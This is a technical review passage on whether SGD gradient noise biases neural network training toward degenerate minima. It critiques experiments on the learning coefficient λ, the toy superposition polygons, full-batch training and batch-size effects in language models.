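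Displacement can also slow down without noise. A classifier that already labels every example correctly can keep reducing its cross-entropy by increasing its weights. For a single weight with loss exp(−w), gradient descent in continuous time gives w = log(1 + t). On log-log axes, this curve has a slope of about 0.14 at t = 1,000.

A falling learning rate has a similar effect. If η decreases as t^(−1/4), the variance of a random walk grows as t^(1/2) and the slope is ¼. This may well explain the results for the image classifiers, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker first trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, then with SGD at 0.00001 for 2,000 steps. For ResNet18, the displacement curve changes abruptly at the switch, near step 5,000. A falling learning rate can't explain the results for the language models or MNIST, where the rate was constant.

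For example, suppose Adam has moved the weights by a distance of 10, and SGD then adds an ordinary random walk of length 0.5 at right angles. The total distance grows from 10 to only 10.0125. A line fitted to steps 5,000 to 7,000 has a slope of about 0.004, the value reported for the two ResNets, although the motion under SGD is Brownian.

The loss landscape of the image classifiers may not have been singular. The researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained a new output layer. If the pretrained layers stayed frozen during the SGD phase, the trained part was a linear classifier. Its loss is convex, so its set of minima can't cross itself.

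### Tempering in the moons experiment

To test the claim about the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks on 512 points from two interlocking half-moons. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and trained for 200 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128. The researchers discarded runs that did not converge and grouped the remaining solutions into clusters. They compared the share of solutions in each cluster with a posterior sampled by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

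Before tempering, SGD favoured one cluster. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the shares almost matched those of the posterior, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. For two clusters, this is about the difference between shares of 50:50 and 43:57.

However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ after comparing how well different values fitted the observed distribution of SGD solutions. The choice of ξ also determines whether D rises or falls with λ. For a given d_s, D falls as λ rises if ξ is above one, but rises if ξ is below one. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is small, but their value of 0.5 implies that it is slower there.

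The reference posterior isn't independent of SGD either, because the SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ̂. Unless the chains moved between clusters many times, the share in each cluster partly reflects these starting points.

The SGD runs were also short. Each pass had four batches, so a run had 800 steps, or 8 units of time in the diffusion approximation at this learning rate. Directions with curvature well below 1/8 could not have reached equilibrium, so the final weights in those directions still depend on the initial weights and the path of descent.

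The fitted temperature is also implausible if one takes the formula literally. With ξ = 0.5 and a walk dimension above 2, D is greater than one. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes has an average loss of 0.69, so under exp(−L/D) weights with zero loss would have less than twice the density of weights that produce random guesses. Such a distribution would put most of its probability on untrained networks. The experiment may show that adjusting one number can bring two sets of cluster shares closer together, but it gives little support to the proposed mechanism.

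### A network of polygons

A small network with known critical points allows a more direct comparison. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

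Each input has its own column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many critical points, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In a 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the sixth has length zero, so the network ignores one input. A plus sign means that, for an ignored input, the network outputs the constant 1/12, the input's average value, instead of zero.

| Critical point | Loss | λ |
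|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 0.10417 | about 5 (estimated) |
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so λ = 17/2. The 5-gon leaves three more parameters free, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, so λ = 14/2.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started one set of runs near a 4-gon so that the weights would pass several critical points. They started 400 other runs at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss repeatedly stayed level near a known critical point and then dropped, and λ̂ rose at every drop. One observed sequence went from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon.

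This is consistent with the claim that, among minima of equal loss, those with smaller λ are favoured. To reduce the loss, a network usually has to constrain more of its parameters, which raises λ. Chen and colleagues compare the pattern with deep linear networks, where gradient descent learns the strongest components first. We therefore can't infer from the pattern that gradient noise causes it.

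In Monte Carlo samples, the posterior moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as the amount of data grew from 600 to 700 examples. The free-energy formula predicts this change at 601 examples with the effect of the prior included, and at about 445 without it. The calculation uses the full squared error as the loss, but the likelihood printed in the paper contains half of it. With half the squared error, the prediction would be about 1,300, so the formula agrees with the samples only if the sampler used the full error.

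With 1,000 examples, the formula makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon, but none of the SGD runs moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. SGD did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, although the formula makes the 5-gon about 30 times as probable. A lower effective temperature would act like more data and could explain that move, but it would favour the 6-gon even more strongly. The 5⁺-gon is not the most probable of the three at any temperature, so these runs did not sample a posterior, tempered or otherwise.

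Chen and colleagues suggest that distance or a high barrier could prevent the move to the 6-gon. Vanishing gradient noise could also explain why runs stay at the 5-gon. If the sixth arrow is short enough and its bias is clearly negative, its output is zero for every example, so no example's gradient changes the arrow or the bias. SGD can revive this unit only if the bias is close enough to zero for some input to activate it, a restriction the posterior sampler doesn't have. At the 5⁺-gon the unit is active, but λ = 8.5 means that the loss curves in every direction except rotation, so the weights could leave only if the loss increased.

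Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link between SGD and the posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw in training but were inconclusive for two. The posterior can also make transitions that were not seen in training, such as the one from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

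### How far to trust estimates of λ

For the polygons with the lowest loss, Chen and colleagues could calculate λ exactly. For most networks, researchers have to estimate it by adding noise to the trained weights, pulling them back towards their starting point and measuring how much the average loss rises. With ideal sampling at the usual temperature of log n (where the posterior has temperature 1), the variance of the estimate is at most about λ/(2·log n). For λ = 100 and a million examples, the standard deviation is at most about 1.9.

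Real samplers may fall well short of this. In model A with c = 0 and equal weights w1 = w2 = w, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηw². Once w² exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out the same problem in deep linear networks, where the loss has degree four or more and the gradient therefore grows faster than the weights. Samplers with a fixed step size can therefore fail far from the minimum, and they need to stay near it to give usable estimates.

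Deep linear networks are a good test for samplers that estimate λ, because a formula published in 2024 gives their exact λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared several samplers on these networks, with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a form of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients. They conclude that such samplers can recover real information about the local geometry, although no theory explains why. The test doesn't measure the errors in networks with nonlinear units, whose true λ is usually unknown.

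The estimate also requires the starting point to have the smallest λ in the region the sampler explores. At the point (a, 0) in model B, λ is 1/2, but if the sampler reaches the line w1 = 0, the estimate will also reflect the smaller value of 1/4. During training, the weights may not be at a minimum, and λ̂ can then be negative. Chen and colleagues obtained negative values even near some very degenerate critical points. They could avoid negative values by adjusting the sampler's step size, and the ranking of the critical points was correct even without the adjustment.

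Hennick and De Baerdemacker used plain SGLD with one chain of 400 steps and no burn-in. At their step size of 10⁻⁵ and a pull of strength 100, the pull reduces a displacement by at most about 0.1% per step. In flat directions, the chain would therefore end before the pull and the noise balanced. They also note that the estimator is sensitive to batch size. Their λ̂ values may still rank similar networks correctly, but they are a weak basis for a formula that depends on the actual value of λ.

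### The shape of a low-loss region

In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) explored a network's loss landscape using Langevin noise instead of mini-batch noise. Their network had 900 parameters and learned random labels for 300 random inputs in three classes. They trained it with Adam until the loss was almost zero, then followed the full-batch gradient with added isotropic noise at a range of temperatures.

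In a quadratic bowl, each curved direction adds T/2 to the average loss. The measured loss was proportional to T, and its fluctuations matched those of a bowl with 20 to 60 curved directions. This corresponds to an estimate λ̂ between 10 and 30, far below the maximum of 450 for 900 parameters. The effective number of examples contributing to the loss was about equal to λ̂, which suggests that a few inputs near the decision boundary constrain the weights.

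The curvature at the points visited grew in proportion to the temperature, and fluctuations in the loss died away more slowly at lower temperatures. In a quadratic bowl, neither the curvature nor the decay rate would depend on temperature. Jules and colleagues instead describe the landscape as a flat region with exponentially rising walls, which come from the cross-entropy loss. When they let the weights diffuse without any gradient, the loss hardly changed up to a certain distance and then rose by orders of magnitude.

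A single weight x with loss exp(x − 30) + exp(−x − 30) behaves the same way. At temperature T, the weight moves almost freely until it reaches a point where the loss and the curvature are both about T. The estimate λ̂ is roughly 1/(29.4 − log(1/T)), which is 0.040 at T = 0.01 and 0.064 at T = 0.000001. The true λ is 1/2, because the loss is quadratic very close to its minimum at x = 0.

An estimate that is nearly constant over several orders of magnitude in temperature can therefore be far from the true λ. It may reflect the width of a flat region between walls, even if that region contains no singular point. Random labels and a small network may exaggerate this effect, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the region SGD would reach. But the posterior at ordinary sample sizes depends on the same widths, so λ̂ may describe the posterior better than the true λ does.

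## What happens when the noise is reduced, removed or increased

Comparing trained networks with a posterior shows where training ends, but not why it ends there. A more direct test is to change the gradient noise in a real training run and see whether the result changes. But few experiments change only the noise. A larger batch reduces the noise but also the number of steps per pass through the data, and a higher learning rate increases both the noise and the length of every step.

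### Large steps without noise

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, but with long steps it still tends to settle in flat regions. In model A with c = 1, it can settle only at points with ηT below 2, where T = w1² + w2² is the curvature across the valley.

Without noise, a run that starts at (5, 0.202), almost on the hyperbola, where the curvature T is about 25, settles next to its starting point when η = 0.01. When η = 0.1, the error in w1·w2 changes sign and grows by half at every step. After about 15 steps, w1·w2 is swinging between roughly −3 and 5, and these swings reduce the imbalance between the weights. By step 22 the run has settled near (3.57, 0.28), where T is 12.8, about half its starting value.

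Stable steps have a weaker bias of the same kind. To a good approximation, gradient descent with learning rate η follows the continuous-time path for the loss

L + (η/4)·|∇L|².

For SGD, the penalty uses the average squared length of the batch gradients instead of |∇L|². This average equals |∇L|² + tr(Σ)/B, so one part of the penalty comes from the step size and another, (η/4)·tr(Σ)/B, comes from the noise. On the hyperbola with label noise, the noise part is exactly the weight decay that produces the same drift towards balanced weights. A deterministic penalty can therefore reproduce at least some effects of random batches.

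### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In the table, each full-batch run from the third row on keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
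| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipped to a length of at most 0.25 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on the squared gradients of blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| Learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping, neither of which imitates noise, recovered about 18 of the 20 missing percentage points. The training loss was then similar to SGD's, but the error was about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for SGD. Only this remaining gap might be an effect of noise on generalisation. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate together closed the gap, but doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered the accuracy, to 93.75 per cent. Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference, as one would expect if SGD already has the bias that the penalty adds.

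The batches don't have to be unpredictable for SGD to train well either. When SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy fell only to 95.25 per cent. Geiping and colleagues traced this small drop to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch. With a form of normalisation that does not depend on the batch, the difference in accuracy was within the normal variation between runs.

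Random crops and flips still changed the training images on every pass. To remove this randomness as well, the researchers stored ten altered copies of each image and used the full set at every step. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, against 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same copies. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, while SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its default settings and 90.07 per cent after retuning.

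These experiments show that a network can reach SGD's accuracy without random gradients. The noise covariance may still matter, because the penalty on block gradients contains the trace of that covariance. The two methods may also reach different regions, since two classifiers with 95.7 per cent accuracy can disagree on up to 8.6 per cent of the images. Plots of the loss along random directions looked similar for both methods, but in a network with millions of weights such plots mainly reflect the average curvature and reveal little about λ.

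Simple artificial noise did not help much. The full-batch baseline reached 75.42 per cent without noise, 61.41 with additive noise and 79.25 with multiplicative noise. But the baseline was so undertrained that these results are weak evidence of which minimum a complete run would reach.

### When every example is new

The full-batch study repeated a small data set many times. Large language models often see each piece of text only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two situations on three tasks:

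- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, or on 50,000 of them repeatedly;
- ConvNext-T, a newer image classifier, on ImageNet, or on 128,000 of its images repeatedly (here even the "single-pass" runs made ten passes, with random changes to the images);
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the web text collection C4, or on about 100 million tokens of it repeatedly.

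When compared after equal numbers of steps, runs with large batches stayed ahead of runs with smaller batches throughout training if the data was fresh. With repeated data, the large-batch runs were ahead at first, but then their test performance levelled off and the smaller-batch runs overtook them.

Vyas and colleagues next changed the batch size during single-pass training and kept the learning rate fixed. When GPT-2-small switched from 64 to 512 sequences per batch after 2,880 steps, its loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. At equal loss, its predictions soon differed from those of a large-batch run about as much as the predictions of two large-batch runs with different starting weights differed from each other. They conclude that single-pass SGD follows the path of noiseless gradient descent, with fluctuations around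 it.

This is good evidence that noise did not select a different function in these experiments. It does not show which weights the runs reached, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simple version of their hypothesis fails for weights. In model A, label noise moves the weights along the hyperbola without changing the function, so this motion would pass both tests. Fresh data also keep the gradient noise from vanishing, which should allow such motion to continue longer than on repeated data. Their supporting theorem does not apply to this motion because it covers a quadratic loss with isotropic noise, where the curvature is the same everywhere and the weights cannot drift towards lower curvature.

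The comparison used equal numbers of steps, so the runs with batches of 512 sequences also processed eight times as much text as those with 64. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) instead compared batch sizes at equal amounts of text. They trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, and tuned the optimiser separately for each size. All four optimisers, including plain SGD, gave their lowest loss with the smallest batches. GPT-2 reached about the same loss with batches of 1 and 512.

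Marek and colleagues attribute earlier poor results with small batches, including those of Vyas and colleagues, to badly chosen settings. The Adam optimiser divides each update by a running average of past squared gradients. If its decay rate per step stays fixed, the average covers less text when batches are smaller, which makes it noisier. Adjusting the decay rate so that the average covered the same amount of text at every batch size removed the problem. This criticism may apply to the GPT-2 runs of Vyas and colleagues, but not to their ResNet runs, which used SGD with momentum.

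Small batches can do better than large ones when both train on the same amount of text, because they allow more steps. In sequences of 512 tokens, 600 million tokens provide about 1.2 million steps at a batch size of one but only 286 at a batch size of 4,096. When the number of steps is equal instead, small batches can do worse because each step is noisier. These two main results are therefore compatible, and neither requires noise to select a better minimum.

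Batch-size schedules provide similar evidence. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a language model that started with small batches and later used larger ones finished pretraining with a loss 0.0166 below that of a small-batch control, but the difference shrank to 0.0053 after the learning rate had fallen to zero. Much of the small-batch run's disadvantage disappeared with the learning rate, as one would expect if it came from fluctuations rather than from a worse region. The schedule took 43 per cent fewer steps than the small-batch control. A control that used large batches throughout took 75 per cent fewer, but finished with the highest loss of the three.

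*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through language-model pretraining but kept small-batch updates in the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions, which would be 10,000 directions in a model with a billion weights. Keeping those updates removed up to 59.5 per cent of the loss gap caused by the larger batch over the next 8 per cent of training, while doing the same in a random subspace of equal size barely helped. Much of the immediate effect of batch size therefore comes from steep directions, although the position along a minimum set depends on flat ones. A slow drift in the flat directions might not affect the loss within such a short period.

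The paper's analysis of a noisy quadratic loss also explains why retuning the learning rate cannot fully compensate for a change in batch size. The correct adjustment grows with the square root of the batch size in some directions and in proportion to it in others, depending on the ratio of curvature to noise, so no single learning rate is right for every direction.

### When language models repeat their data

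*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) also states that single-pass training removes the small-batch advantage, but notes that in image classification with many passes, small batches may still give a lower test loss despite a higher training loss. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found a similar pattern in language models trained repeatedly on the same one billion tokens, with the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes tuned for each batch size.

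| Model size | Lowest validation loss, 64 sequences | Lowest validation loss, 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million weights | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million weights | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.977 | 3.124 |

Late in the largest model's training, batches of 512 gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss. Too few steps therefore cannot explain the higher validation loss, which Min attributes to weaker regularisation by gradient noise.

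But the same model also did worse with batches of 16 than with batches of 64, again with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss. If smaller batches always regularised more, batches of 16 should have done better. Min's explanation is that the additional steps eventually lead to overfitting. The learning rate also differed between batch sizes, so the noise did not simply change in proportion to 1/B.

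Other kinds of variation gave part of the benefit of small batches. When Min recombined the documents into new sequences on every pass, the loss of the 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 3.124 to 3.064 for batches of 512, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 for batches of 64, so the gap between the two batch sizes shrank by over a third. The best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 with further regularisation of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

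Min also tried to recover the benefit of small batches by other methods, including adding structured noise to large-batch gradients. Some looked promising, but none gave gains as clear or consistent as those from changing the data and embeddings. So although the gradient penalty worked in image classifiers, there is not yet a general method for replacing small-batch noise. These results are only weak evidence that such noise is irreplaceable, because the added noise may have had the wrong covariance or strength.

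### Measured degeneracy under different settings

Lau and colleagues tested whether noise leads to more degenerate weights, which accuracy and loss cannot show. They estimated λ, a more direct measure, in ResNet18 networks during training on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time with five runs for each value.

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
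| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

The estimate λ̂ was lower and test accuracy was higher with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. Most runs reached a training loss close to zero.

The effects of noise and step size cannot be separated in the learning-rate runs, because both increase together. The same is true of momentum, which also acts like a higher learning rate. With a momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would with none.

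The batch-size runs come closer to isolating the noise. They used the same learning rate and number of steps, while the noise covariance differed by a factor of 64. Although the number of passes through the data rose from 32 with the smallest batches to about 2,000 with the largest, every run lasted equally long in the time units of the diffusion approximation.

Some differences remain. If the network used its standard batch normalisation, changing the batch size also changed the averages used for normalisation, and so the function that each step trained. The training losses were also not exactly equal. Two cross-entropy losses near zero may differ by a large factor and occur at points where the loss rises at different rates.

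Low λ̂ estimates may also reflect low curvature rather than degeneracy. For the batch-size runs, the sampler took 2,500 steps of size 2·10⁻⁷. At the usual temperature, a direction with curvature 0.1 would reach only about a fifth of its equilibrium variance in that time. Such directions contribute less to λ̂ than steep ones, so a flatter network can have a lower λ̂ even if its λ is the same. On the hyperbola of model A, for example, λ is 1/2 everywhere, but an estimate from a short chain would be lower at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1).

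Even an accurate estimate of λ would not be enough to tell how the noise had its effect. The noise could have switched off surplus units, moved the weights along a valley or carried them over a barrier. It could also have changed the path of the initial descent without favouring degenerate minima later.

In an earlier version of their work, Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD on handwritten digits. Entropy-SGD is meant to minimise the free energy around the weights instead of the loss alone. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights 80 times with each optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512. Both optimisers gave a λ̂ of about 1,000, but entropy-SGD's was lower. This shows that the estimate responds to an optimiser designed to find large low-loss regions, but it does not test the effect of gradient noise, because the two optimisers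 minimise different objectives.

The earlier version also cautions against treating λ as a measure of test error. For a Bayesian average over the weights near a minimum, the expected test loss is approximately the population loss at the minimum plus λ/n. With 60,000 examples, reducing λ by 100 lowers the λ/n term by only about 0.0017, and the population losses at two minima can easily differ by more than that.

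### Changing only the noise covariance

A stricter experiment would start several runs from the same partly trained network, with the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps. Every run would use the full gradient, and batch normalisation would use fixed blocks of images, as in the work of Geiping and colleagues. The runs would differ only in the noise added to the gradient:

- no noise;
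- (g₁ − g₂)/√2, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two independent batches of size B;
- isotropic noise with the same total variance.

The second kind has the same mean (zero) and covariance (Σ/B) as ordinary mini-batch noise, but its higher moments can differ. After the noisy phase, all runs would continue without noise at a small learning rate until they reached the same training loss. This would remove temporary fluctuations before the researchers measured λ̂ and the trace of the Hessian.

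The noiseless run would show the effect of the step size. A difference between it and the run with batch-like noise would be due to noise, and a difference between the two noisy runs would be due to the shape of the covariance. Measuring both the trace and λ is necessary because noise can lower the trace without changing λ, as on the hyperbola of model A.

Suppose a network has 10 million weights and its batch noise is concentrated in 1,000 steep directions. Isotropic noise with the same total variance would have 10,000 times less variance in each of those directions, and its effects could take far too long to appear. Matching the variance in those directions instead would multiply the total by 10,000 and could ruin the training. An experiment comparing the two kinds of noise would therefore need to test several strengths of isotropic noise, because finding no effect from weak noise would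 prove little.

Computation is another obstacle, since one full-batch gradient on CIFAR-10 takes about as much as 390 steps with batches of 128. A variant that needs less computation would keep ordinary batches and add fresh label noise of different strengths, with the batch size, learning rate and number of steps fixed. This changes the noise but not the landscape for squared error, but for cross-entropy, random labels also move the minimum, so the comparison would no longer isolate the noise.
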